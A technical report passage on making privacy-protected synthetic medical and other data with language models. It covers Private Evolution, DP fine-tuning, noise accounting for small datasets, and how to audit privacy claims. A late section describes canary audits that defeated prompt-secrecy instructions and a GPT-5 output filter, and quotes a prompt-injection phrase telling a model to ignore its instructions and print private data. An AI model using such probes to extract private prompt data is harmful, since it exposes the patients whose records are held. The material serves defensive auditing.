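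The main competing methods work from marginals, which are counts for small groups of columns, such as how many patients are over 60, female and diabetic. They add noise to these counts and build a table that fits the noisy counts. This works well when relations between two or three columns explain most of the data, but badly when a pattern involves many columns, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional yes-or-no column.

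Tran and colleagues tested this with an artificial table in which the label depends on whether a row has an odd or even number of positive values. Changing the sign of any one value changes the label, so the synthetic data has to preserve every column for a classifier to predict it. With five columns, classifiers trained on the competitors' data did no better than guessing, while one trained on Tab-PE's data had an AUC of about 0.8. The table below shows the accuracy of classifiers on two real datasets with complex patterns, at ε = 1.

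| Data used to train the classifier | Artificial Characters | Person Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Tab-PE | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| PrivGSD, which evolves whole tables to fit noisy counts | 40.4% | 56.5% |
| AIM, which chooses which marginals to measure | 23.2% | 59.5% |

Tran and colleagues chose these datasets because they have patterns that marginals miss. On the datasets that most earlier studies used, Tab-PE was about one percentage point less accurate than AIM, though it was 28 times as fast in a speed test on simulated data. A hospital can check which kind of table it has by comparing shallow decision trees, which combine only a few columns, with deep ones. If both predict equally well, AIM is probably the better choice. But this comparison uses the real records, so the synthetic table's privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

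Like TabPATE, Tab-PE requires the range of each numerical column to be public or to come from a separate DP estimate. At ε = 1, Tab-PE did best when it produced 10% to 20% as many rows as the real table, which keeps the number of votes per candidate high. For 1,000 patients, that means 100 to 200 synthetic rows.

### What the theory proves

The privacy guarantee holds however bad the candidates are. Whether they come to resemble the real data is a separate question, and the first proof that they do relied on the unrealistic assumption that every real record appears many times. Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), in *Private Evolution Converges*, removed it. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the synthetic records would have to move to match the real ones. For n records described by d numbers each, they proved that the expected error is at most about

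d · D · (√ln(1/δ) / (nε))^(1/d)

where D is the largest possible distance between two records and the formula leaves out some slowly growing factors. The proof covers a version that differs slightly from the usual one in how it turns noisy counts into probabilities. The theorem sets the noise at twice the level that its proof sketch uses, which is wasteful but safe.

The bound falls to zero as the number of records grows, but the exponent 1/d means that halving it takes 2^d times as many records. McMillan and colleagues point out that even a small text embedding with 128 numbers would need about 2^128 times as many, so the result hardly explains why the method works for text.

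It does explain why extra rounds can make the output worse. If E₀ is the error of the first candidates and e is the error that noise and sampling cause, the error after T rounds is at most

(1 − γ)^T · (E₀ − e) + e

where γ is the share of the remaining distance that each round removes. Suppose e is 0.2 and γ is 0.3. If the first candidates are poor, with an error of 1, the bound falls to 0.76 after one round and keeps falling. If they start with an error of 0.1, it rises to 0.13 after one round and then approaches 0.2. Simulations by Gonzalez and colleagues showed the same pattern, which fits the finding by Swanberg and colleagues that one round was best. A hospital whose model already writes realistic letters should therefore run few rounds, or none.

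In September 2026, McMillan and colleagues better explained why the method works on text. Most changes to the 768 numbers in a typical embedding don't correspond to any sensible letter, and they estimated that a language model's variations of text effectively differ in only about 15 dimensions. Their bound replaces d with k, a measure of how many dimensions the model's output effectively varies in, so the size of the embedding no longer matters. If k were 15, halving the error would still take about 33,000 times as many records. The theory now shows why a suitable generator helps, but the hospital can't use it to predict how good its letters will be.

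### When Private Evolution fails

The proof by McMillan and colleagues requires that variations often move towards the real data. If the model can't write anything closer to the real letters, voting can't improve the results. Lin and colleagues describe a severe case, in which Private Evolution had to produce images of handwritten digits using a generator trained on ordinary photographs. A classifier trained on the images it produced at ε = 1 recognised only 27.9% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Replacing the generator with a simulator, a conventional program that produces images from adjustable settings, raised this to 89.1%. A hospital would face a similar problem if the model didn't know a disease or a style of letter, and a simulator such as Synthea might then be a better source of candidates.

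Private Evolution can also lose a whole group of patients, even without noise. McMillan and colleagues give an example with two distinct groups, one with 70% of the records and the other with 30%. Suppose the method keeps three candidates, two for the larger group and one for the smaller, and makes two variations of each. The larger group's votes are then split among four variations, at 17.5% each, and the smaller group's between two, at 15% each. The top three all belong to the larger group, so the smaller one disappears. It may never return, because later variations start from the survivors. Drawing candidates at random instead of keeping the top three delays this loss but doesn't prevent it.

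Their remedy, called GAPE, selects candidates that together lie close to all the votes, so it doesn't choose near-duplicates just because each has a high count. They proved that it keeps every well-separated group above a certain size if at least one candidate starts near each group. This minimum size grows roughly with the square root of the number of records. In tests on medical abstracts and Reddit posts, GAPE performed about as well as the existing versions overall and covered more of the real data when epsilon was large. When epsilon is small, a hospital can't rely on GAPE to preserve a small group of patients.

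### Noisy statistics and a program that generates rows

A data holder can replace voting with a few statistics, add noise to them, and let a language model fill in the rest. *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, April 2026) did this with data from 120 lower-secondary students in each of three years. Each student's record had 68 numbers, showing how long the student spent on an electronic mathematics textbook at four times of day in each of 17 weeks, plus a low, average or high exam result.

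Ito and colleagues gave the models very little private information. For each time of day, they calculated the average share of zeros, meaning weeks in which a student didn't use the book, and added noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. They put these noisy shares in a prompt that also described the school setting and the data format. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each wrote a Python program to generate synthetic students. The researchers ran the programs, pooled the output and drew 120 students at random.

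The programs depend on the real students' records only through the noisy shares, so by the post-processing property, the programs and any number of rows they generate have the same guarantee. The model providers also see only the noisy shares. Asking a model to correct differences between the output and the real table would break this guarantee.

A small school can release only a few useful statistics. If all 120 students contribute to four shares, one student can change each share by at most 1/120, and the standard formula requires noise of about 6 percentage points on each. Publishing a share for each of the 68 combinations of week and time of day would raise the noise to about 26 points, making most of the shares useless. The model has to generate everything else from general patterns of student behavior learned in training.

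Ito and colleagues compared the result with a small neural network that they trained with differential privacy at the same epsilon. Both matched the real data about equally well on statistics such as means, maximums and standard deviations, and the scripts took far less engineering work. The comparison doesn't include scripts written without the noisy shares, so it is unclear how much the real data contributed. The network had also been pretrained on data generated by language models, which may be one reason the two methods did equally well.

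The synthetic data were close to the real data on these statistics, but that didn't make them reliable for research. Four researchers analysed the synthetic student data and then submitted 25 requests to check their findings on the real data. For each request, they rated how well the findings held up.

| Result on the real data | Score | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| No findings held | 0 | 8 |
| Some findings held | 0.5 | 16 |
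| Most findings held | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports the average of 0.36 as 36% of findings holding on the real data, but it is an average of rough ratings, not a count of individual findings. The table shows the problem more clearly, since only one request in 25 had most of its findings hold. The yearly averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.50, even though the three synthetic datasets were about equally close to the real ones on the standard statistics. A partner can use such data to write and test an analysis but shouldn't publish findings from it.

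### Checking findings on the real data

For this reason, Ito and colleagues add a second stage. A researcher develops an analysis on the synthetic data and sends the code to the school. Someone there checks that the code won't output individual records, runs it on the real data and returns the results. This stage adds no noise, because its purpose is to find out whether a result is true.

The two stages together therefore don't satisfy differential privacy. Exact averages can reveal one student's value, as the clinic's mean ages could, and the synthetic data's ε of 1 doesn't limit that risk. Ito and colleagues measure the privacy of the whole process by a weaker standard, worst-case membership inference privacy. DP protects a student even if the attacker knows all the other records. The weaker standard assumes the attacker knows only that student's record and the population from which the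 other 119 students came, so uncertainty about the others helps protect that student.

They express the risk as a number, μ. The attacker's task is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, with centres μ standard deviations apart, a single number came from. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can identify at most 2.7% of members if μ is 0.4, and 9.2% if μ is 1. If the first stage has a value of μ and the second ν, the total is √(μ² + ν²). For example, values of 0.4 and 1 give a total of about 1.08.

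The value for the first stage follows from its DP guarantee, but the second stage has no mechanism that enforces a limit, so Ito and colleagues estimated its value by attacking the results. They ran each request on 64 resampled datasets that contained a given student and 64 that didn't, then tested how well the outputs revealed whether the student was included. They describe the added leakage for the most exposed student as moderate, but acknowledge that a better attack might find more and that a single μ didn't fit the measured results well.

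The kind of analysis affected leakage more than the amount of output did. One researcher's requests returned relatively few numbers but leaked much more than the other researchers' requests. That researcher was looking for causal relationships with a technique sensitive to outliers, so one unusual student could noticeably change the answer. A school that limits only the number of requests could approve the riskiest ones.

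The measure also doesn't cover reconstructing parts of the dataset from many exact answers. Ito and colleagues also used differences between the synthetic and real results to improve the prompt for the following year. The next year's synthetic data satisfy DP only for that year's students, because the prompt contains information from exact results about the previous year's students. The feedback produced no significant improvement, so there is little reason to accept this complication.

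### Private seeds

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes a method that stays much closer to individual records. It starts from a real text, called a seed, and masks identifiers that follow a fixed pattern, such as phone numbers. A small summarising model then writes several shorter versions, five in the tests. The method scores how similar each version is to the seed, adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. A larger language model writes a variation of that version, then a variation of the variation. Finally, filters remove texts that are too similar to the seeds or look memorised.

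The larger model receives a summary of one real person's record, but never the original text. If the hospital uses a commercial model for this step, the provider can read every summary.

The formal guarantee, proved for an epsilon of up to 1, covers only the noisy choice among the five versions, not how the summarising model produced them. Suppose a patient's letter describes a lighthouse keeper and all five summaries mention the lighthouse. Picking one completely at random would give the choice an epsilon of 0, but the hospital would still pass on a summary about a lighthouse keeper. That summary would almost certainly not exist without the patient's letter. No useful epsilon covers that difference, so the finished text doesn't satisfy differential privacy at the stated level.

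The similarity filter also compares the synthetic texts with the real seeds without adding noise, so it uses the private data again outside the guarantee. The proof for the noisy choice also appears to allow for too little noise. It assumes that changing the record can change the scores by 1 in total, but each of the five scores can change by up to 1, so their combined change can be as large as √5, about 2.2. The standard formula would require 2.2 times as much noise.

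The method may still be useful as an informal protection. Ma and Rajtmajer compared it with Private Evolution on Reddit posts about financial hardship, with no noise in either method. They trained a small model on each set of synthetic posts and tested how often it correctly predicted the next word of real ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, accuracy was 32.8% for private seeds and 19.9% for Private Evolution. On medical abstracts, the two were almost equal. When they added noise at epsilons of 1, 2 and 4, Private Evolution did better with both of the larger models they report, even though its guarantee covers the whole output.

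Ma and Rajtmajer argue that private seeds resist membership inference better, since the attacks' AUCs were mostly close to 0.5. For Private Evolution with GPT-4o-mini on the Reddit posts, one attack had an AUC of 0.79 and another 0.22, which becomes 0.78 if the attacker reverses the guesses. But the generator in those runs never saw a real post, so these scores are more likely to reflect a difference between the two groups of posts than copying. The scores near 0.5 for private seeds may not measure copying either. None of the three attacks searches the synthetic posts for one person's unusual combination of facts, and Ma and Rajtmajer acknowledge that an attacker might rebuild someone's profile by combining several posts.

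## Fine-tuning with differential privacy, and the cost of a guarantee on small datasets

A hospital can also satisfy differential privacy by training a model on its records with DP-SGD, whereas in-context generation avoids training on them. The trained model can write any amount of text without further privacy loss, but the method usually needs tens of thousands of records. With only the clinic's 32 records, any DP method has to hide most of what makes the data worth sharing.

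### How DP-SGD works

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. For each letter, the training software can compute a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts that letter better. An unusual letter can have a very large gradient, which gives one patient a lot of influence over the model. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits that influence in every step:

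1. Draw a batch of letters at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each letter.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and change the weights by a small multiple of the result.

If gᵢ is the gradient of letter i, ‖gᵢ‖ its length and B the batch size, the result in step 5 is

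(1/B) · (Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise)

Suppose C is 1 and the lighthouse keeper's letter has a gradient of length 5. Clipping divides that gradient by 5, but leaves a routine letter's gradient of length 0.4 unchanged. No letter can then change the total by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

The hospital then has to calculate the total privacy loss, a process called accounting. Suppose training takes 100 steps that each use every letter, and σ is about 37. The standard formula gives ε = 0.13 at δ = 0.00001 for each step. Simple addition gives a total ε of 13, and the advanced composition theorem gives about 8. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives 1, with a smaller delta. The training is identical in all three cases, so a hospital that relied on the older formulas would add far more noise than it needs. Random batches reduce the loss further, as they do in DP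 inference.

According to Ponomareva and colleagues, DP-SGD takes much more computation than ordinary training. Clipping is the slowest part because most training software doesn't give easy access to each example's gradient. DP-SGD also needs much larger batches to tolerate the noise, and its best settings can differ a lot from those for ordinary training.

Fine-tuning with DP works better when fewer weights are trained. Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on film reviews, business reviews and news articles. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, improved classifiers trained on the synthetic text by up to 11 percentage points compared with training all the weights. Without DP, training all the weights often works better. The likely reason for the difference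 is that DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Training 20 million weights instead of 8 billion makes the vector 20 times shorter.

The guarantee covers one training example, so if each letter is split into ten paragraphs, ε = 1 for each paragraph becomes about ε = 10 for the whole letter, which is a weaker guarantee. Smaller examples also make results look better at the same stated epsilon, so Ponomareva and colleagues consider it largely meaningless to compare studies that define an example differently.

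### Any amount of text for one privacy budget

Once training ends, everything the model writes is post-processing, so, unlike with DP inference, the hospital can generate any number of letters without weakening the privacy guarantee. Kurakin and colleagues found that classifiers generally improved when trained on more synthetic text than the original dataset contained, though the benefit eventually shrank.

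The hospital can also generate more letters than it needs and discard the bad ones, as long as it judges them without looking at the real letters. *SynBench* reports that such filtering recovered some of the lost quality. Selecting the synthetic letters that most resemble real ones uses privacy budget, and Ponomareva and colleagues suggest allocating, for example, ε = 9 to training and ε = 1 to selection.

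This weakens the usual argument for in-context generation, which is that not training on the records protects privacy. With DP-SGD, a model is trained on each record many times, yet there is a proven limit on what it can reveal about any one of them. There is no such limit for a model that was never trained on the records but has them in its prompt.

Data generated with a privacy guarantee can still be useless. Ward and colleagues tested DP-2Stage, which fine-tunes GPT-2 with DP-SGD, at ε = 10. Their attack did no better than guessing, with a mean AUC of 0.50. But classifiers trained on the synthetic tables also had an AUC of 0.50 on real data, compared with 0.92 for RealTabFormer, which leaked the most. A table of random numbers would have done equally well on both tests, so the failed attack is weak evidence that DP-SGD can protect useful data. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is better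 evidence, because their DP-SGD models learned something from the records and still revealed none of the planted drug names.

DP inference methods apply differential privacy to in-context learning. Ward and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the two are incompatible because in-context learning has no training stage to protect.

### Choosing between the three DP methods

The table compares the methods for text, mostly using the survey by Ponomareva and colleagues.

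| | DP fine-tuning | DP inference | Private Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the records | Whoever trains the model | Whoever runs the model | Only the hospital |
| Access to the model | Weights | Probabilities or logits for each token | Ordinary text output |
| Amount of text | Unlimited | About 25 texts of 200 tokens from 1,000 records at ε = 10 | Usually no more texts than there are records |
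| Records needed | Preferably tens of thousands | A separate batch for each text | Preferred below 5,000 |
| Computing cost | Expensive training, then ordinary generation | Several to hundreds of model calls per token | Several rounds of rewriting |
| Text unlike the model's original training data | Copes best | Copes moderately well | Copes worst |

The figure of 25 texts applies to older DP inference methods. InvisibleInk, with batches of seven, could produce about 140 texts from the same 1,000 records. *MAPLE* (2026), which improves the first candidates in Private Evolution, describes DP inference and Private Evolution as complementary. That seems reasonable, because a hospital that can't send its records to an outside model has different needs from one that runs its own model.

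According to the survey, DP fine-tuning almost always gives the best text when there are enough records and computing power. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) cites evidence that DP fine-tuning of even a moderately sized model outperforms Private Evolution. *SynBench* found no clear winner when it tested both methods with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on nine collections of medical, financial and legal text. The table shows results for six of these collections at ε = 4. The scores are F1, in percent, for whichever classifier did best when trained on the real records.

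| Collection | Records | Always guessing the commonest labels | Fine-tuning without DP | DP fine-tuning | Private Evolution | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug side effects | 5,102 | 41.8 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 61.3 | 82.1 |
| Financial news | 5,620 | 50.2 | 80.4 | 66.4 | 48.5 | 91.1 |
| EU laws | 4,942 | 36.1 | 63.4 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 89.9 |
| Discharge summaries (MIMIC) | 4,971 | 52.5 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 76.3 |
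| Discharge summaries (N2C2) | 620 | 53.2 | 75.5 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 87.4 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 10,301 | 9.1 | 53.0 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 74.0 |

Private Evolution did much better on the side-effect posts and the laws, and DP fine-tuning did much better on the news. Noise caused most of the drop in fine-tuning's scores. Private Evolution lost less to noise but usually scored lower than fine-tuning when neither was private. On the news, for example, it scored only 55.3% without privacy.

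The benchmark also includes EPSVec, which steers a model with one noisy direction, and a diffusion model, which builds text by gradually removing noise. The diffusion model was the strongest DP method on the 620 discharge summaries, but at strict privacy settings it produced empty or random text for several collections. The best result from each of the four methods closed only 53% to 76% of the gap between guessing and real data.

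Weakening the guarantee didn't reliably improve the data. On the EU laws, the same classifier scored 49.0% with DP fine-tuning at ε = 0.5 but 35.9% at ε = 4. *SynBench* suggests that the methods don't make good use of a larger privacy budget. Larger models didn't reliably help either. With DP fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama did best on the side-effect posts, while the 1-billion-parameter version did best on asylum cases at every epsilon tested.

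These results conflict less with the survey than they seem to. The nine collections have between 620 and 10,301 records, and the survey recommends DP fine-tuning for collections with tens of thousands. Private Evolution was also at a disadvantage because it had to use a very small model, when its main attraction is that it can use a strong commercial one.

No published comparison appears to test all three methods under the same conditions. InvisibleInk's discharge summaries scored up to 0.75 on MAUVE at ε = 10, while DP fine-tuning in *SynBench* scored close to zero on most collections at ε = 4 or below. These scores don't show that DP inference is better, because the studies used different epsilons and MAUVE depends on the embedding model used to compute it.

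For tables, the hospital may not want any of these methods. Ponomareva and colleagues say the dominant algorithms are still those that add noise to selected counts and build a table from the noisy counts. The useless tables from DP-2Stage are consistent with that view.

### Text the model had already seen

A DP guarantee for fine-tuning doesn't cover anything the model learned in its original training. Kurakin and colleagues point out that earlier studies used GPT-2 to make "private" versions of film reviews that were probably in its original training data. They avoided this by removing every passage of 50 or more tokens that their model's original training data shared with the test collections.

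*SynBench* measured how much such overlap matters. About 9.5% of the side-effect posts appeared in a public web collection that resembles Llama's training data, which may partly explain why Private Evolution did well on them. In a controlled test with OLMo-2, whose training data are public, replacing unseen records with ones from that training data raised the share of the possible improvement over guessing that was achieved by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. The effect is small but consistent, and it wouldn't apply to a hospital's unpublished letters.

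The same benchmark ran membership attacks on unusual records and found more successful guesses than the DP bound allows at a few false-positive rates. Earlier exposure to the data, which the benchmark suggests as a possible explanation, can't account for a real violation, because the guarantee holds regardless of the model's earlier training. The excess must come from either an error in the code or chance. Chance is more likely, because with only about 100 trials per setting it can move an AUC by about 0.06 either way. On the side-effect posts, the AUC was 0.39 at ε = 4 and 0.58 at ε = 0.5, which makes little sense as leakage because the weaker guarantee had the lower AUC.

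### Fifty counts from 32 patients

A simple release of counts shows why small datasets are so difficult. Suppose the clinic wants to describe its patients with 50 counts, such as how many are over 60 and how many have high blood pressure. One patient could be in all 50. To keep the total at ε = 1 by simple addition, the clinic can spend only 0.02 on each count. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, with a standard deviation of

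√2 / ε = √2 / 0.02 ≈ 71

The true counts all lie between 0 and 32, so the noise is much larger than they are. A noisy count of −40 or 90 would not be unusual. A hospital with 10,000 patients would add the same noise, because the noise has to hide one person, and one person changes a count by 1 however many others there are. But there the noise would be only 0.7% of the total.

Tighter accounting reduces the noise when there are many counts. With Gaussian noise and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of counts, so it falls from 71 to about 26.

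| Release at ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of 32 patients | As a share of 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 counts, simple addition | 71 | 221% | 0.7% |
| 50 counts, tighter accounting | 26 | 82% | 0.3% |
| 5 counts, simple addition | 7.1 | 22% | 0.07% |
| 1 count | 1.4 | 4% | 0.01% |

An error of 26 is still useless when there are only 32 patients. For five counts, Gaussian noise would give an error of 8.3, slightly worse than simple addition. Raising epsilon to 10 would cut the noise on 50 counts to about 3.5, but would leave almost no proven protection.

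The clinic could release one or two counts with reasonable accuracy. It could also release a single breakdown into non-overlapping groups, such as ten age bands, with noise of 1.4 on each count. Each patient is in just one band, so the privacy losses don't add up. But each band would have about three patients, so even this noise would badly distort the counts.

Fine-tuning involves estimating far more numbers from the data than the 50 counts. In the earlier example, 100 steps at ε = 1 required a σ of about 37. With LoRA's 20 million weights, the noise in each step would be about 5,000 times as long as the largest total that 32 clipped gradients could produce. With 40,000 letters, the noise would be about four times as long as the largest possible total. Training can still succeed with that much noise, because the noise points in a random direction at each step and partly cancels out, while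 the gradients continue to point in similar directions.

Ponomareva and colleagues call Private Evolution the only one of the three methods that can work with fewer than about 1,000 records. That claim needs a cautious reading, because on the 620 discharge summaries Private Evolution scored 54.6% at ε = 4, barely above the 53.2% from guessing. The clinic has a twentieth as many records.

### When a close match is itself the disclosure

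Better-designed noise can't remove the underlying problem. Suppose a generator produces a near-copy of a patient's row 90% of the time when that patient is in the records, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Ignoring delta, its epsilon is at least ln 900, or about 6.8. At ε = 1, that 90% would have to fall to about 0.27% or less. With a rare disease, each of the 32 patients may be unique, so a generator can't represent all of them faithfully and still meet the guarantee.

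With many patients, a table can match the data closely without matching any one person. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and always lie between 0 and 100, the average age of 32 patients typically differs by 2.7 years from the average of everyone with the disease, because of who happened to attend the clinic. Releasing that average at ε = 1 adds noise of 4.4 years. For 10,000 patients, the typical difference is 0.15 years and the noise is only 0.014 years. The noise would barely affect what the large hospital's partner learns, but the clinic's partner would lose most of the information.

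If the clinic's synthetic table matches the average age of its 32 patients to within a tenth of a year, that precision is information about these particular people. It adds almost nothing to what readers can learn about the disease, because the 32 patients are an imprecise sample. A resemblance score that rewards such precision therefore partly measures disclosure.

Ward and colleagues also argue that language models sometimes behave more like tools that lightly alter their examples than like models that learn general patterns. If so, the output looks realistic because it stays close to real rows. Their TabPFN run that exposed all 128 exemplars supports this. Their wider evidence is mixed, because attack success on the fine-tuned models correlated only weakly with how closely the synthetic tables matched the real ones. TVAE, an ordinary neural network, also produced tables nearly as useful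 as RealTabFormer's, and the digit-matching attack found nothing in them. However, TVAE trained on hundreds to tens of thousands of rows, so its success is weak evidence about a table with 32.

### What public knowledge can supply

One could reply that a modern model can write realistic records without the 32 patients, because the public text it was trained on already shows how age and blood pressure are related and what a discharge letter looks like. Kurakin and colleagues give some support for this. In several of their tests, classifiers trained on DP synthetic text did as well as or better than classifiers trained directly on the real text with DP. Going through synthetic data should generally make a classifier worse, but they argue that the generator's original training makes up for this by adding a massive amount of public data.

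This is enough for a partner who only needs plausible records to test software or train staff, since a model can write them without the clinic's records, as Patient-Zero does. The clinic could then use a small privacy budget to release one or two noisy facts, such as how many patients are women.

It doesn't help a partner who wants to learn what is unusual about these 32 people. If the patients respond to a drug differently from those in published studies, the model will generate the published pattern instead, and nothing in the fluent output will reveal the error. The literature on a rare disease may also consist of a few case reports about real people, perhaps including the clinic's own patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the model learned from those reports.

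If 20 such clinics pooled their records, they would have 640 patients, and the noise of 26 on each of 50 counts would be about 4% of the total instead of 82%. Someone would then have to hold the records of all 20 clinics or combine them securely.

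## Judging a privacy claim before release

A research partner or an ethics board usually sees only the finished table and a sentence claiming that it protects privacy. That claim may be based on a proof that leakage is limited or on attacks that found no leakage, and the two need different checks.

### Checking a differential privacy claim

Judging a privacy claim starts with the total epsilon and delta for everything the data holder has released from the same records. When delta is negligible, a release can multiply the odds that a given person is in the records by at most e^ε. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain patient is in the records, the release can raise that to at most 23% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 8.

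Delta matters most when there are few records. Ito and colleagues used δ = 0.001 for 120 students. That value would permit a process that publishes one random student's full record 12% of the time. Their method can't do that, but a reader who knows only epsilon and delta couldn't rule it out.

Next, the reader should find out whether the guarantee covers a row or a person. Ito and colleagues reject guarantees for single events because such guarantees protect people unevenly. For an inherited disease, even a guarantee for each patient may be too narrow. If four siblings are in the table, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each patient becomes about ε = 4 for a fact that all four share. Relatives are also a source of outside information. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that someone can use relatives' genetic information to identify a person in a dataset even if those relatives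 can't access the dataset.

The third check is to list every step that used the real records. Suppose a team generates five tables at ε = 1 each, compares them with the real patients and sends the partner the best one. The five tables have a total ε of 5 by simple addition, and the comparison uses the records again with no guarantee. The label "ε = 1" would be wrong even though the partner receives only one table. Choosing the prompt, tuning the settings and filtering the output cause the same problem if they involve the real records. A team can avoid this problem by using public or artificial records for these steps. The partner should ask for a log of all runs, including discarded ones.

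The proof also has to cover the code that ran. Vinod and colleagues found a mismatch between proof and code in a published method, and an ordinary hospital project is likely to get less scrutiny. Using a maintained library, such as OpenDP for simple counts, is safer than writing the noise code from scratch.

Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover information already in the model from its earlier training, for example from a published case report. The hospital can check for this by running the model with no patient data and searching the output for its patients' rare details. Because this check uses the real records, the hospital should rely on it only to decide whether to use that model, not to filter the final output.

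### True inferences about a group

Differential privacy doesn't prevent true conclusions about a group, even when they hurt people in it.

Suppose a DP table made from 40,000 letters shows that patients on a certain drug often develop kidney disease. An employer who knows that a worker takes the drug can now guess that the worker may fall ill. The guess may well be right, and the worker may lose a promotion over it. But the employer would have drawn the same conclusion if the worker's letter had not been in the collection, so the DP guarantee held. A hospital that worries about such harm has to decide whether to publish the finding at all, because a smaller epsilon won't prevent the harm unless it adds enough noise to hide the finding.

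### Checking an informal claim

The common informal claim that "no synthetic row matches a real patient" is weak, because a row that copies a patient's record with one digit changed wouldn't count as a match. A useful claim includes the attacks used, what the attacker knew, and the number of members (patients whose records were in the prompt) and non-members tested. For example, "The strongest of five attacks correctly identified 6 of the 100 patients in the prompt and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 others" is much easier to judge.

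The attacker in the test should know at least as much as the people who could obtain the table. A neighbour may know a patient's age, job and year of diagnosis, and an insurer may also have the patient's medical test results. If the hospital plans to publish its prompt and the name of the model, the attacker should have both and be able to run the prompt with and without a patient's record.

The test should also use the table the hospital will release, or at least one generated from the same number of exemplars and with the same number of synthetic rows. A test of 100 synthetic rows is weak evidence about the privacy of a release of 10,000 rows from the same prompt.

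Rare rows need their own result, because the average in the earlier benchmark didn't show how exposed they were. Their exposure is also hard to measure because there are so few of them. With ten rare patients in the prompt and ten outside it, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.13. A single score of 0.6 for such a group is therefore almost uninformative, so the hospital would have to repeat the test over many random splits of its patients.

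### Planting canaries in a private prompt

Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, designed an audit for services that keep sensitive exemplars in a prompt and answer questions from outsiders. It can test both informal protections and DP methods, and it doesn't need access to the model's weights or probabilities. The auditor repeats these steps, usually about 100 times:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, replace one exemplar with a canary.
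2. Send the service a question that makes the answer depend on whether the canary is there.
3. Guess from the answer whether it was.

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that the answer always gives the canary away.

The most effective canary was a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, paired with a label the model would otherwise rarely choose. The researchers also tried false statements, such as "The sun rises in the west," and strings of rare word fragments. They got the best results by giving the model the canary and asking for its label, or by telling the model to answer 1 if that exact string was in its instructions and 0 if it wasn't. An automatic tool for improving prompts made these questions only slightly more effective.

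As with the earlier attacks, the results give a lower bound on epsilon, here the larger of two:

ε ≥ max( ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) )

The first term is the familiar bound, and the second is the equivalent bound for guesses of "absent". Both omit delta. Suppose an auditor runs 50 trials with the canary and 50 without, and guesses "present" in 45 of the trials with it and 5 of the trials without it. Both terms are then ln 9, or about 2.2. Using confidence limits instead of the observed rates lowers the bound to about 1.4, which is still enough to disprove a claim of ε = 1.

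Choi and colleagues first tested three informal protections on a task in which the model labels sentences as subjective or objective. Two were instructions in the prompt, based on winning entries in a competition on keeping prompts secret. The third had GPT-5 check each answer and replace it with "None" if it leaked sensitive information. The audit detected the canary every time against all three protections, with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1.

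The GPT-5 filter failed because it searched for private text, and the answer was only a label, "1" or "0", just like an ordinary answer. That label still revealed whose record was in the prompt. However, the attacker had to know the whole canary in advance. The test therefore shows that an outsider can confirm a record they already have, but it doesn't show that they can extract one they have never seen.

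They then tested two DP methods, each with 20 exemplars divided among ten prompts. The first counts the label from each prompt as a vote, adds noise to the counts, and returns the label with the highest noisy count. The second is for free text. It converts the ten answers into embeddings, averages them with noise, and returns the closest of ten texts that the model wrote without any private exemplars. For both methods, detection improved as epsilon rose, which the theory predicts.

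At large values of epsilon, the measured lower bound levelled off well below the stated guarantee. The attack might have been too weak, so Choi and colleagues varied the number of prompts. With a single prompt, the measured leakage came close to the guarantee, but with more prompts a gap remained even without any noise. This is probably because the canary affects only one prompt, and normal variation in the other answers partly hides its effect. Aggregation itself therefore seems to give some protection, but nobody has proved how much, and an attacker who could predict the other answers might remove it.

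The auditors looked at the noisy vote counts and the noisy average rather than the final answer. This is a fair test of the guarantee because it covers those values too, but an ordinary user sees only the answer and would learn less.

The paper's abstract describes existing methods as either leaking everything or becoming nearly useless, which fits the free-text method better than the voting method. The free-text method's quality hardly improved at any epsilon. The voting method regained most of the accuracy it could reach once the measured epsilon reached about 0.4, although it stayed less accurate than an unprotected prompt.

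### Why a failed attack sets no upper limit

The GPT-5 filter also shows that a failed attack can be misleading. Choi and colleagues tried an ordinary prompt injection on the same protected service, telling the model to ignore its instructions and print its private data, and the attack did no better than guessing. A different question to the same service revealed the canary every time, so a company that had tried only the injection could have wrongly reported that its filter prevents leakage.

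An upper limit on epsilon has to hold for every possible attack, dataset and output, but a test samples only a few of each. A test can also miss rare events. If a generator copies a patient's full row in 1% of runs, an auditor who does 50 runs with that patient in the prompt has a 61% chance of never seeing a copy.

A failed attack is worth reporting if the same attack easily detects canaries in an unprotected prompt, because the protection has then probably had some effect. The evidence is strongest for the canary, prompt and model tested, and weaker for a patient whose record looks quite different. If the model behind the API changes, the test needs to be repeated.

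### Auditing a finished table or set of letters

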